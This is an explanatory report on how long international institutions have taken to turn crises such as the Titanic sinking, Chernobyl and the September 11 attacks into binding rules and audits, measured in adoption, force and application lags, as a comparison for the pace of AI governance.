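# How long international institutions take to respond to crises, and how that compares with the pace of AI

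## How the delay between a crisis and a new obligation is measured

When a disaster crosses borders, or exposes a danger that no country can manage alone, governments often respond with new international rules. The Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986 led to two conventions on warning and assistance, the wreck of the oil tanker Torrey Canyon in 1967 led to a convention on pollution from ships, and the 2008 financial crisis led to stricter standards for banks. How long such responses take now matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because governments have begun to discuss international rules for it and its abilities change from month to month.

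In cases like these, the delay has ranged from five months to more than sixteen years, partly because the figures measure different things. Governments took five months to adopt the Chernobyl conventions. The sixteen-year figure runs until MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, took legal effect, years after governments had agreed on a text. A fair comparison needs the same start and end points for every case.

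### From shock to application

The count starts with a shock: an accident, an attack, an epidemic, or a discovery, such as that of a hidden weapons programme. Governments later decide to negotiate. If the talks succeed, they end in adoption, when a conference or an organization's governing body formally approves a text.

Adoption does not yet create an obligation, meaning something a state must do under a treaty or an international body's binding rules. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, explains in *Conventions* that adoption concludes "only the first stage of a long process". Governments usually sign the text next. A state that has signed must not act against the treaty's purpose, but the duty to carry the treaty out comes only with ratification, the state's formal consent to be bound, usually given after approval at home. Ratification dates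 from an age of slow communications, when rulers wanted to check that an envoy had not exceeded instructions. States still use it because, as a United Nations handbook on treaty clauses explains, the interval gives them time to win domestic approval and pass the necessary laws.

A shock can speed up signing without doing much for ratification. In 1999 the UN General Assembly adopted a convention against the financing of terrorism, and by September 2001 it had 42 signatories. Three months after the attacks on New York it had 131. But Elsig and Milewicz point out in *The Politics of Treaty Signature* that ratification took a long time in many of the states that had signed. Measuring the delay only up to signature would therefore make the response look very fast.

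Entry into force is the date from which a text legally binds the states that have accepted it, and only those states. Application comes when states carry out the obligation and someone can check that they do. Three lags follow, each starting at the shock:

- The adoption lag ends when a conference or governing body adopts the text.
- The force lag ends when the text enters into force.
- The application lag ends when most of the states that the obligation covers are carrying it out.

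The adoption lag is a fair measure of how quickly diplomats can agree, but a poor guide to when ships or reactors became safer. The application lag is the right figure for that, though it is the hardest to date because states rarely begin to comply on the same day.

### The legal routes

Governments can reach a new rule by several legal routes, which differ mainly in whose consent they need and when they need it.

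A new treaty requires the most steps. Each state has to agree at the conference and then again at home, and the treaty takes effect only when enough of them have done so. Negotiators set that threshold, and a demanding one can stall a treaty indefinitely. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until all 44 states listed in its annex have ratified it, as *Nuclear Powers' Disarmament Obligation* (2013) explains. The United States is one of them, and its Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Provisional application can partly remedy this by letting states start to carry out a treaty before it binds them. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, for instance, allowed any ratifying state to declare that it would observe the central ban before the treaty took effect.

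Amending an existing treaty used to be no quicker. Under the older shipping conventions, an amendment usually needed explicit acceptance by two thirds of the parties, which could be more states than the convention itself had needed to enter into force. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 version of the Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. According to IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*, a new convention adopted on 1 November 1974 included all of these amendments. It entered into force on 25 May 1980, more than thirteen years after governments had agreed the 1966 changes.

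The 1974 convention introduced a different procedure, tacit acceptance. An amendment now takes effect on a set date unless enough states object before then. For most of the technical annexes, the default period is two years from the day governments receive the text, and IMO's Maritime Safety Committee can shorten it to one. Blocking an amendment takes objections from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. This procedure is faster because a government that does nothing no longer holds an amendment back. IMO puts the usual wait at 18 to 24 months. One set of amendments on roll-on roll-off ferries, from April 1988, entered into force 18 months later, on 22 October 1989, according to the list in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*. Tacit acceptance requires a treaty that already contains the procedure, so it can't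 speed up the response on a subject that no treaty covers.

A third possibility is a decision by the governing council of an existing body whose members agreed to a rule-making process when they joined. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, maintains more than 12,000 standards, recommended practices and procedures in this way. ICAO estimates that it takes about two years to go from a first proposal to adoption, though it can shorten or lengthen the schedule depending on the matter's priority. This figure is not directly comparable with IMO's 18 to 24 months, which is the time between a rule's adoption and its entry into legal force.

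Finally, governments can agree on a non-binding standard, which has legal effect in a country only once that country writes it into its own law. This avoids the wait for international ratification, and governments sometimes choose a non-binding agreement for that reason alone. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was made a political agreement to avoid a vote in the US Senate. It puts the declarations on AI that governments issued at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 in a similar category, closer to signals than to institutions. A government can also easily abandon an agreement it never ratified, and the United States later left the Iran deal. A non-binding text may have a very short adoption lag and no force lag, since it never enters into force. Its application lag can still last years, because every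 country has to pass its own legislation.

### The Titanic: 21 months or nearly 21 years

The rules on safety at sea that followed the loss of the liner Titanic illustrate how far apart the lags can lie.

| Event | Date | Time since the sinking |
|---|---|---|
| The Titanic sinks | 15 April 1912 | |
| A conference opens in London | November 1913 | 19 months |
| Delegates sign the first convention | 20 January 1914 | 21 months |
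| Five European states ratify it | 30–31 December 1914 | 2 years 8 months |
| Planned entry into force | 1 July 1915 | 3 years 2 months |
| Delegates sign a second convention | 31 May 1929 | 17 years 1 month |
| The second convention enters into force | 1 January 1933 | 20 years 8 months |

The sinking of the Titanic killed 1,505 people, according to DVIDS's *International Ice Patrol remembering Titanic 110 years later*. The German Emperor proposed a conference and Britain hosted it. The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)* describes how delegates from 13 countries then agreed on lifeboats for everyone on board, radio watches, regular inspections and an ice patrol. The Spectator (1914), a London weekly, rightly marvelled that they had settled so technical a subject in two months. Most of the 21-month adoption lag came before the negotiations, since 19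 months had passed by the time the delegates met.

The Spectator also assumed, wrongly, that ratification was certain. War broke out in the summer of 1914, and only five of the 13 participants went on to ratify: Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. Even Britain, when it deposited its ratification on 30 December 1914, reserved the right to delay enforcing some provisions until the fighting ended.

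Records disagree on whether the 1914 convention ever came into force. UK Parliament's *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*, an entry in the British treaty database, lists it as in force on 1 July 1915, but according to IMO's *History of life-saving appliances requirements*, the First World War prevented this. The most likely explanation is that the database repeats the date written into the treaty, which Marine Review (1914), an American shipping magazine, had printed more than a year in advance. The convention may have formally bound the few states that had ratified it, but this made little difference in practice. No country brought it fully into force, though some applied parts of it, according to Marine Review's *International Conference of 1929 Agrees on All Measures to Increase Safety* (1929). The Spectator's *Safety at Sea* (1929) described the convention as ineffective and out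 of date, and reported that none of the ratifying states had enforced all of it.

So governments negotiated again, and eighteen delegations signed a new convention on 31 May 1929. The convention entered into force on 1 January 1933, according to the New Zealand foreign ministry's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea with Annexed Regulations*, which makes the lag from crisis to entry into force 20 years and 8 months. New Zealand acceded late, and the convention did not bind it until February 1935.

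But one part of the response, the ice patrol, was working within months. The US Navy sent ships to watch for ice off Newfoundland in 1912, and two cutters of the Revenue Cutter Service, a forerunner of the Coast Guard, took over in 1913, according to *Coast Guard's International Ice Patrol* (Johnson, 2026). On 7 February 1914, 18 days after the signing in London, the US president ordered the service to begin the international patrol that the convention provided for, according to the Coast Guard Aviation Association. A single government could do this with ships it already had, but it could not put lifeboats and radio watches on every country's liners.

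The 21-year force lag is an extreme case because a world war intervened. If peace and the timetable had held, the lag would have been a little over three years.

### How long treaties usually take

Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a non-governmental organization that works on intellectual property, provides a rough baseline. It tabulated the time from agreement to entry into force for copyright and patent treaties and, for comparison, for treaties on other subjects, from outer space to tobacco. Among the 19 treaties in the second group with usable dates, the median time was 1.86 years and the mean was 3.42 years, according to KEI's figures.

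One of KEI's dates is wrong. It lists the Mine Ban Treaty as entering into force on 1 March 2009, more than eleven years after its adoption, but the United Nations gives 1 March 1999. Correcting the date lowers the mean to 2.89 years and barely changes the median, which becomes 1.81 years. Twelve of the 19 treaties took less than two years to enter into force. Three treaties account for most of the gap between the median and the mean: the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (10.7 years), the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (9.1) and a convention on underwater cultural heritage (7.2).

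The table offers little evidence that the number of ratifications a treaty needs explains the delay. The UN climate convention of 1992 needed 50 and had them in 1.86 years, while the two slowest treaties needed 35 each.

KEI chose these 19 treaties for comparison with intellectual property law, not at random, and many are well-known agreements with wide support. The averages also leave out treaties that had not entered into force when KEI compiled its table, such as a 2005 convention on choice of court agreements. Both the selection and the omissions probably make treaties look quicker than they are. The figures also start at adoption, so measuring the response to a crisis requires adding the adoption lag. A treaty that took 21 months to adopt and then waited the median time would have a force lag of about three and a half years.

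### What slows negotiation and ratification

Political scientists have looked for the causes of delay in larger collections of agreements. Their studies measure either the length of the talks or the wait for ratification, and none of those discussed below measures from the start of a crisis. Such data would omit the nineteen months between the sinking of the Titanic and the opening of the London conference.

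The broadest source on the talks themselves is a dataset of 170 multilateral negotiations, introduced in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (Gilligan and Simonelli, 2006). It records how long each negotiation lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part. *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) used 168 of these cases and found that when an intergovernmental organization made the first proposal, talks on security lasted longer and talks on other subjects were shorter. This is evidence against a simple rule that existing institutions speed up talks, but it is only a correlation. Organizations may well take the lead on security questions that were going to be difficult anyway.

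In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) studied a random sample of agreements and found that those with no end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with a fixed or short term. They attribute this to negotiators fighting harder over terms they expect to live with for a long time. Governments in a hurry could therefore agree on something temporary, but they would have to come back to it later.

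Trade talks provide more data, though trade is very different from disaster response. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional agreements and found that talks took longer when more countries took part and when those countries came from different regions. Both conditions apply to global safety rules. Lechner and Wüthrich, in *Seal the Deal?* (2016), examined 198 trade negotiations and found that democracies generally finished faster than autocracies. But democratic leaders became reluctant, which slowed talks, once an agreement demanded new commitments on about a fifth or more of the provisions in their established template.

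In *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, Onderco and Vignoli (2025) studied the ratification of disarmament treaties from 1976 to 2020. States took longer to join treaties that bound them more strictly, and rivalry with another state slowed them further. They joined sooner when a treaty's terms were precise. They also joined sooner when it delegated more authority to third parties, which is surprising because governments might be expected to avoid outside supervision. The evidence that alliances sped up ratification was weak.

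Andersson Sundén and colleagues found a weak sign of the same pattern in a database of 128 arms control agreements. Agreements with more verification had a slightly smaller share of signatories that failed to ratify, but neither verification nor any other design feature they tested had a statistically significant effect. Their work came out of a two-day research sprint and measured how many signatories had not ratified, so it does not overturn Onderco and Vignoli's larger study, which measured how long states took. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suspect that domestic politics matters more than treaty design, but they base this on individual cases and earlier research and did not test it. Elsig and Milewicz's study of 52 treaties from 1990 to 2005 offers some support. States that took a larger part in negotiating a treaty were more likely to sign it, but not more likely to ratify it promptly.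 The diplomats who write a treaty have little say over what happens to it in their parliaments, and the longer it waits there, the more likely it is that the government will change before it is ratified.

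## The Chernobyl accident of 1986 and the nuclear accident conventions

After the Chernobyl accident, governments largely avoided the long wait for national parliaments to approve treaties. They adopted two conventions exactly five months after the explosion, and the first took effect a month later. Both deal with the aftermath of an accident. One obliges states to warn each other, and the other sets out how they can request and send help. Governments did not adopt a convention on running reactors safely until more than eight years after the explosion.

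### From explosion to entry into force

| Event | Date | Time since the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor 4 explodes | 26 April 1986 | |
| Sweden detects radiation and Moscow admits an accident | 28 April 1986 | 2 days |
| G7 leaders call for a convention | 5 May 1986 | 9 days |
| The IAEA's board decides to convene experts | 21 May 1986 | 25 days |
| Experts begin drafting | 21 July 1986 | 12 weeks |
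| Experts agree on both texts | 15 August 1986 | 16 weeks |
| The IAEA's General Conference adopts both conventions | 26 September 1986 | 5 months |
| The Early Notification Convention enters into force | 27 October 1986 | 6 months |
| The Assistance Convention enters into force | 26 February 1987 | 10 months |
| A conference adopts the Convention on Nuclear Safety | 17 June 1994 | just over 8 years |
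| The Convention on Nuclear Safety enters into force | 24 October 1996 | about 10½ years |

The Soviet government did not warn other countries about the explosion. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant noticed unusual radiation. Swedish experts worked out from the wind that it had come from the Soviet Union, but Soviet nuclear officials said they knew of no incident, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. At nine that evening, the Soviet government admitted in a few sentences, quoted by The Cipher Brief, that an accident had damaged a reactor.

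The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, met in Tokyo soon after the accident. Their *Statement on the Implications of the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident* (1986) criticized Moscow for withholding information and called for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents "with the least possible delay". The talks took place at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, to which both Cold War blocs already belonged. Experts from 62 countries finished both texts in less than four weeks, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). As with the Titanic, more than half of the adoption lag had passed before the talks began.

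### What the drafters already had

The experts could work so fast partly because much of the text already existed. In February 1982 the IAEA's Board of Governors had asked for a study of how countries could help each other after a nuclear accident, which led to the agency's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* (1984). A second group, with participants from 19 countries including the Soviet Union and the United States, met in May 1984 to consider when a country should warn its neighbours and what it should tell them. This led to the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985).

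Neither set of guidelines was binding, but the drafters of the 1986 conventions used them heavily. The 1985 guidelines recommend reporting a release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance", a phrase that also appears in the first article of the Early Notification Convention. Both documents list nearly the same information to share, including the nature and time of the accident, weather conditions and monitoring results. IAEA staff had also prepared drafts of both conventions, which the Australian delegate called invaluable.

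Counting from the board's request in 1982, the conventions took four years and seven months. The guidelines show that by January 1985 experts had already described the danger to neighbouring countries and worked out what a useful warning should contain, but governments had left it all voluntary. Twenty months later they made a good part of it binding, and it is hard to think of a reason other than Chernobyl.

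The hardest question, which the guidelines had not settled, was whether the duty to warn should cover nuclear weapons. Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain proposed that it should apply to every nuclear accident that could affect another country. Until the day before the final meeting, the American delegate had instructions to oppose any inclusion of weapons, even an implicit one. The compromise was a one-sentence article under which states "may notify" others of accidents that the convention does not cover. India's delegate complained of "congenital defects" but did not block the texts. If the supporters of full coverage had held out, the conventions would probably not have been ready for the September conference.

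### Why three consents were enough

Each convention enters into force thirty days after three states have consented to be bound. A state can consent by signing, unless it signs subject to ratification (Centre for International Law, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). Three states consented to the Early Notification Convention on the day it was adopted, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, so it took effect on 27 October. The Assistance Convention received its third consent later.

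Argentina's delegate criticized both parts of this arrangement. He said that a government that signed without adding a condition would bind itself by mere silence, and he called the small number of consents "a worrying indication" of the interests behind the convention.

The low threshold makes the six-month force lag look better than it was, because hardly any countries had a duty to warn anyone in October 1986. Australia had helped to launch the negotiations and signed in September 1986, but it did not ratify until September 1987, according to the IAEA's status list, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1997). The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* now lists 136 parties, four of them international organizations. An application lag is hard to give because the main duty arises only when there is an accident to report.

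Still, a low threshold suits a duty to warn, because one country's promise to report its accidents benefits its neighbours even if nobody else has joined. An arms control treaty is different, because a state may be unwilling to give up weapons before its rivals do.

### Why Moscow agreed

The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, supported the idea of a convention on early warning within weeks. The Soviet Union had just failed to give such a warning, and a convention would have meant little without Soviet participation. In *Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev* (1986), addressed to the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, he wrote that the first requirement was a system for reporting accidents. He suggested one or more conventions and a larger role for the IAEA. He also complained that others were using nuclear accidents to stir up mistrust between states, and renewed his call for a ban on nuclear tests.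 Supporting the conventions let him present the Soviet Union as a leader on nuclear safety at a time when other governments were accusing it of secrecy.

Soviet leaders were franker in private. *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), the working notes of a meeting on 3 July, records that a government commission blamed the accident mainly on the plant's staff but admitted serious flaws in the reactor's design. The commission's experts expected foreign inspectors to reject this type of reactor. The commission also wanted to restore the Soviet nuclear industry's reputation. A convention about warnings could help do that without exposing the reactors to inspection.

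The conventions required little, but that was probably not Moscow's only reason for accepting them, since it had also offered to go further. The Soviet government's *Programme for Establishing an International Regime* (1986), submitted the day before the conventions were adopted, proposed that all states follow the IAEA's recommendations on the design and operation of nuclear plants. In it, the Soviet Union also promised to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. Gorbachev had even mentioned international checks on reactor safety, "where appropriate", in his letter. Nobody tested these offers in 1986, so it is unclear how far Moscow would have gone.

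The timing was also lucky. *Mr Renton's Call on Dr Hans Blix* (Henderson, 1986), a British official's note of a meeting that November, records Blix's view that the Soviet authorities would not have cooperated in this way even three years earlier. Gorbachev had come to power in March 1985. If Blix was right, the same accident in 1983 might well have led to a slower or weaker response, even though the IAEA already existed.

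Western governments also had a nuclear industry to protect. Japan, the host of the G7 summit, worked to play down concerns about nuclear technology in the leaders' statement, according to diplomatic records described by The Japan Times (2017). In Vienna, Italy's delegate said his government would find it difficult to go on developing nuclear power without public support. Countries on both sides of the Cold War therefore had a reason to reassure the public, and they could do so by promising early warning, which required little of them.

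### What the conventions require

The Early Notification Convention requires a state to notify the IAEA and any country that may be affected "forthwith" if an accident could send significant radiation across a border. The state must then promptly supply technical information that could help those countries limit the harm. Every party must also keep a contact point that others can reach at any time.

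The convention sets no deadline in hours. It also relies heavily on the judgement of the country where the accident happened, which initially decides whether the radiation could matter to other countries. The Dutch delegate pointed this out during the drafting, and the Swiss delegate added that European countries had interpreted the existing radiation guidance very differently after Chernobyl. Parties can opt out of settling disputes through arbitration or the International Court of Justice. Even so, two days of silence after an accident like Chernobyl would clearly have violated the convention.

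Under the Assistance Convention, a country that receives a request for help must promptly decide whether it can provide any and say so, but it is free to refuse. It must also tell the IAEA which experts and equipment it could make available, within the limits of its capabilities. Luxembourg, which had no reactors but was next to a large foreign one, objected that a state responsible for an accident could charge the victims for its help. Its delegate thought Luxembourg was unlikely to sign.

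Neither convention requires a government to build safer reactors, train operators or close dangerous reactors, so a country could comply fully with both and still have another accident like Chernobyl.

### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

States did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, until 1994, just over eight years after the accident. Experts only began drafting it in 1992, so once again most of the delay came before the negotiations. Entry into force required 22 ratifications, including 17 from states with at least one working reactor, and took another two years and four months. The higher threshold made sense because a reactor safety treaty would have achieved little without the countries that run reactors.

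The convention requires its parties to pass nuclear safety laws and to keep the regulator separate from bodies that promote nuclear power. They must also assess the safety of their plants throughout the plants' working lives and prepare for emergencies. If a plant is unsafe and cannot be upgraded, the government should plan to shut it down as soon as practical, though it may consider the country's energy needs when setting the date.

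These duties are legally binding, but they are general and weakly enforced. The convention covers only civil power plants on land, and it contains no detailed technical standards or penalties. The IAEA can inspect nuclear material under its separate safeguards against weapons programmes, but the convention gives it no right to inspect reactors for safety. Each party reports on its own compliance, and the other parties question that report at a review meeting. The first review meeting was in April 1999, thirteen years after Chernobyl. The convention changed little for countries that already had a competent regulator.

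### Two accidents that brought no treaty

On 28 March 1979, seven years before Chernobyl, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, and governments did not negotiate a treaty. The main international response was the Operational Safety Review Teams, which the IAEA set up in 1982. These teams of experts visit a plant when the host government invites them. Blix told his British visitor in 1986 that the teams must not be cosmetic, and that a recent one had found several things to criticize in the Netherlands. But the host government decides whether other countries may read a team's report.

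On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at Japan's Fukushima plant, and three reactors melted down. The IAEA's members endorsed an action plan that September, about as quickly as they had adopted the Chernobyl conventions, but the plan was not binding. The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety also held an extraordinary meeting to consider what the accident meant for their reviews (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2013).

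Switzerland then proposed an amendment to the convention that would have required safety upgrades at existing plants as well as new ones. The parties could not agree on it, and in February 2015, almost four years after the Fukushima accident, they instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, a set of principles that is not legally binding. It states that new plants should be designed to prevent long-term contamination outside the site, and that countries should regularly look for reasonable improvements to existing ones.

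### Did cross-border harm make the difference?

Chernobyl may have led to treaties because it contaminated other countries. The three accidents fit this explanation. Three Mile Island did no real damage abroad, and most of the harm from Fukushima stayed in Japan, although instruments around the world picked up traces of its radiation. *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded that the spread of radiation from Chernobyl had underscored that nuclear accidents are an international matter. The same concern appears in the drafting record, where Luxembourg's delegate, for example, welcomed the talks because a country without reactors was still exposed to its neighbour's.

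But the accidents differed in other ways. In 1979 the IAEA had no guidelines on warning or assistance that governments could turn into a treaty. By the time of Fukushima in 2011, the treaties already existed, so there was no similar gap to fill. The remaining issue was upgrading old reactors, which was expensive, and governments had not settled reactor safety quickly after Chernobyl either. It is therefore fairer to compare the failed Swiss amendment with the 1994 convention, which took eight years and left each country to decide most of the details.

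After Chernobyl, governments agreed on a treaty about warnings in five months but took eight years to agree on one about reactor safety. Cross-border harm may well explain why they wanted binding rules, but it can't explain the difference in speed, because the fallout was the same in both cases. That difference had more to do with how much each treaty demanded and how much of its text was ready. Three accidents are too few to separate these causes further, particularly as none combined serious harm abroad with a lack of prepared rules.

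## The September 11 attacks and mandatory aviation security audits

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments agreed to let outside auditors check airport security in every member state of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The decision took nine months and needed no new treaty. The first audit followed in November 2002, fourteen months after the attacks. Reactor safety inspections, by contrast, had remained voluntary after Chernobyl.

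### From the attacks to the first audits

| Event | Date | Time since the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hijackers attack New York and Washington | 11 September 2001 | |
| ICAO's Assembly adopts Resolution A33-1 | October 2001 | about 1 month |
| ICAO's Council adopts new security standards | 7 December 2001 | just under 3 months |
| Ministers endorse mandatory audits | 19–20 February 2002 | 5 months |
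| The Council approves the plan of action | June 2002 | 9 months |
| The new security standards apply | 1 July 2002 | 9½ months |
| The first audit takes place | November 2002 | 14 months |
| Auditors have visited about half of the member states | late 2005 | about 4¼ years |
| The first cycle of audits ends | 2007 | about 6 years |
| The follow-up visits end | 2009 | about 8 years |

ICAO's Assembly, in which all member states have a seat, meets only every three years, but it was in session that September (Stimpson 2004, *Meeting the Global Challenges*), which helped ICAO respond quickly. The delegates unanimously adopted Resolution A33-1, a declaration on the misuse of civil aircraft as weapons. The resolution instructed the Council, ICAO's smaller governing body, to consider an audit programme and to call a conference of ministers, according to ICAO, but it did not create any audits.

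Delegates from 154 countries attended that conference in Montreal, according to UN News' *UN civil aviation organization to develop new global airport security regime*. Ministers were invited partly to raise money for the audits. Learmount, reporting for Flight International just before the meeting, described raising $15 million as a major objective. The Council approved the plan in June, and ICAO set up an audit unit in July. The conference had expected audits to begin in 2003, so the first one was slightly early.

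### Why no treaty was needed

ICAO already had security standards in Annex 17 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that founded the organization. The ICAO Council can amend these standards without a diplomatic conference, and an amendment takes effect unless a majority of member states object. A state that cannot comply with a standard may notify ICAO of the difference.

The Council used this power less than three months after the attacks. Its amendment of 7 December 2001 extended Annex 17 to domestic flights and added rules on protecting cockpits, checking staff backgrounds and certifying passenger screeners, according to Biernacki's *The ICAO Aviation Security Programme*. Most of it applied from 1 July 2002, but governments gave themselves longer to screen all checked baggage, which became compulsory in January 2006.

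The security audits also had a precedent in aviation safety, which deals with accidents rather than deliberate attacks. In 1992 the Assembly noted that some states might be struggling to supervise their airlines. ICAO began voluntary safety assessments in 1996. ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* records that it carried out 67 within two years and that they confirmed a worldwide problem. The heads of national aviation authorities called for mandatory audits in 1997, the Assembly agreed in 1998, and the programme started in January 1999. Warwick, reporting on the 1998 Assembly for FlightGlobal, wrote that it gave ICAO its first "enforcement" powers.

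Governments took about seven years to get from a stated concern about safety to mandatory audits, with no single shock to hurry them. They needed only fourteen months for security audits, which borrowed heavily from existing programmes. The 2002 conference called for "regular, mandatory, systematic and harmonized" audits, the same four adjectives that the Assembly had used for safety audits in 1998. ICAO also reused most of the principles of the safety audits and drew on a European programme of airport security audits.

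### The voluntary evaluations before 2001

ICAO had been evaluating airport security since 1989, but only in countries that asked. About 140 states requested assistance under this scheme, and by early 2004 ICAO had carried out 120 evaluations and 35 follow-up missions, according to Biernacki. The evaluations revealed what ICAO calls "a significant shortfall in compliance worldwide".

Governments therefore knew before September 2001 that many countries were not meeting standards they had accepted. As with accident warnings before Chernobyl, they had left the matter voluntary. Mandatory security audits might have come eventually, since the safety programme was popular and the same Assembly voted to expand it. But ICAO had run the voluntary scheme for twelve years without making it mandatory, and the attacks are the obvious explanation for the timing of the change.

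### What an audit covered

A security audit checked whether a state was applying the Annex 17 standards. ICAO (2004), a progress report to the Assembly, gives the most detailed description. Four to six months before the audit, ICAO sent the state a questionnaire and a memorandum of understanding setting out the terms. A team, usually of four, then spent about eight days in the country. The auditors examined how well the government supervised aviation security and inspected the measures at one or more airports.

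In the first audit cycle, more than 90% of states would have only one airport audited, and none would have more than three. In China, the auditors visited Beijing, Xi'an and Kunming. A good result in the capital was therefore weak evidence about security at provincial airports, though the auditors' review of national supervision partly made up for this.

ICAO sent the audited state a confidential report within 60 days, and the state then had another 60 days to submit a plan for correcting the problems. Other governments learned which states and airports the auditors had visited, but not the findings, unless the audited state chose to share them. Safety audits were more open from the start, because ICAO gave all members a summary of each one.

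### Who paid

The plan of action would cost about $17 million in its first two years. Dobie reported in the trade publication IFSEC Insider that about $15.7 million of this was to come from voluntary pledges, and that the United States had set aside $1.5 million for the first year. Voluntary funding let ICAO start before its next regular budget, but left the programme dependent on a few willing governments. By mid-2004 ICAO still hadn't secured the money for the whole first cycle, and it had been unable to fit the audits' full costs into its regular budget for 2005 to 2007.

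Member states also lent the auditors, and by July 2004 ICAO had certified 128 experts from 63 countries. ICAO (2025) reports that its safety and security audits have come to rely more on voluntary contributions.

### What ICAO could do about a failing state

The audits were mandatory in that every member was supposed to have one. But ICAO's experts needed a state's permission to enter, as Dobie pointed out, and ICAO could not fine a government or close an airport. It could recommend changes, ask for a corrective plan, offer technical help and come back to check. Because the results were secret, a government that did nothing faced little pressure from other countries.

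ICAO partly changed this in 2010, nine years after the attacks. If auditors now find a "significant security concern" that the state does not resolve quickly, ICAO posts it on a secure website that all members can read. According to ICAO's *Universal Security Audit Programme (USAP)* (2013), auditors had identified 16 such concerns in nine states by July 2013, and five of those states had resolved nine of them. That is a reasonable record, given that the only penalty is embarrassment in front of other governments. Even so, 24 concerns in 11 states were unresolved at the end of 2024.

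Between 2022 and 2024, governments asked to postpone about 30% of ICAO's security audits, often too late for ICAO to send the audit team elsewhere.

### How long application took

The application lag depends on which obligation is meant. For the duty to undergo an audit, it was about four and a quarter years. Auditors had visited 45 states by the end of July 2004, and ICAO planned to reach 60 by the end of that year and 100 of its 188 members by the end of 2005. ICAO seems to have kept roughly to this schedule, since it analysed results from 162 states in August 2007 (ICAO, 2007). According to ICAO, the first cycle ended in 2007 after audits of 181 member states. Nine others were too dangerous to visit under United Nations security rules.

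It is hard to name a date by which states complied with Annex 17 itself. The early audits found states without national security programmes and airports whose programmes were out of date or still in draft. Several of the difficulties involved the new standards of December 2001. By 2007 many governments had bought new screening equipment, but the authorities meant to supervise its use were often short of staff and legal powers.

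ICAO made 172 follow-up visits between 2005 and 2009, usually in the second year after an audit. In the first 74 states, the share of national-level requirements on which auditors had nothing to recommend rose from 31% to 55%, and the share needing major improvement fell from 18% to 7%. These figures probably make the programme look more successful than it was, because ICAO did not visit some of the states that had submitted no corrective plan or made little progress with one.

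Later progress was slow. In the second cycle, which ended in 2013, auditors judged that states lacked, on average, 31% of what an effective security oversight system requires. At the end of 2024, more than 23 years after the attacks, the shortfall was 28%, although ICAO had revised its methods. Average compliance with the Annex 17 standards was about 71%.

### The ship and port security code

Governments also worried that terrorists might attack ships or use them as weapons. In November 2001, IMO's Assembly called for a review of the organization's security measures and agreed to hold a conference. In December 2002, fifteen months after the attacks, that conference adopted the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code as part of an amendment to SOLAS, the convention on safety at sea. Thanks to tacit acceptance, the code entered into force on 1 July 2004, a force lag of just under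 two years and ten months.

The code required much more new work than an audit. Shipping companies had to assess the risks to each ship, write a security plan and appoint a security officer, and governments had to arrange the same for ports. Shipping also had less to build on than aviation. IMO had issued security guidelines after hijackers seized the cruise ship Achille Lauro in 1985, but they mainly concerned passenger ships.

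Compliance rose quickly around the deadline. Shortly before it, the International Chamber of Commerce cited an IMO survey in which only about 9% of ships and 5.4% of ports had approved security measures. On 1 July 2004, governments reported approved plans for more than 86% of ships and 69% of port facilities, according to MarineLink (2004). The two counts may not cover the same ships and ports, but many governments evidently approved a large number of plans in a few weeks. They probably did not examine all of them carefully.

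IMO has no power to monitor compliance or punish governments, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions on Maritime Security*. The pressure comes instead from port authorities, which can detain a ship without a valid security certificate or refuse it entry. Shipowners therefore had a commercial reason to be ready on time, which airports lacked when ICAO's auditors came. But approved paperwork is only a partial measure of security. In a January 2008 background paper, IMO expressed concern about reports that some governments had not fully applied the code and that enforcement had slackened in places.

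### Security Council resolution 1373

The United Nations Security Council responded fastest. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks, it unanimously adopted resolution 1373, which requires all states to prevent and suppress the financing of terrorism, among other measures. The Council set up a committee to monitor the resolution and gave states 90 days to report what they had done, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001).

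The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes its decisions binding on every member and allows it to impose sanctions on those that disobey, as the Washington Institute noted at the time. The resolution overlapped with much of the 1999 convention on terrorist financing but needed no ratification, so it was adopted and took effect on the same day, 17 days after the attacks.

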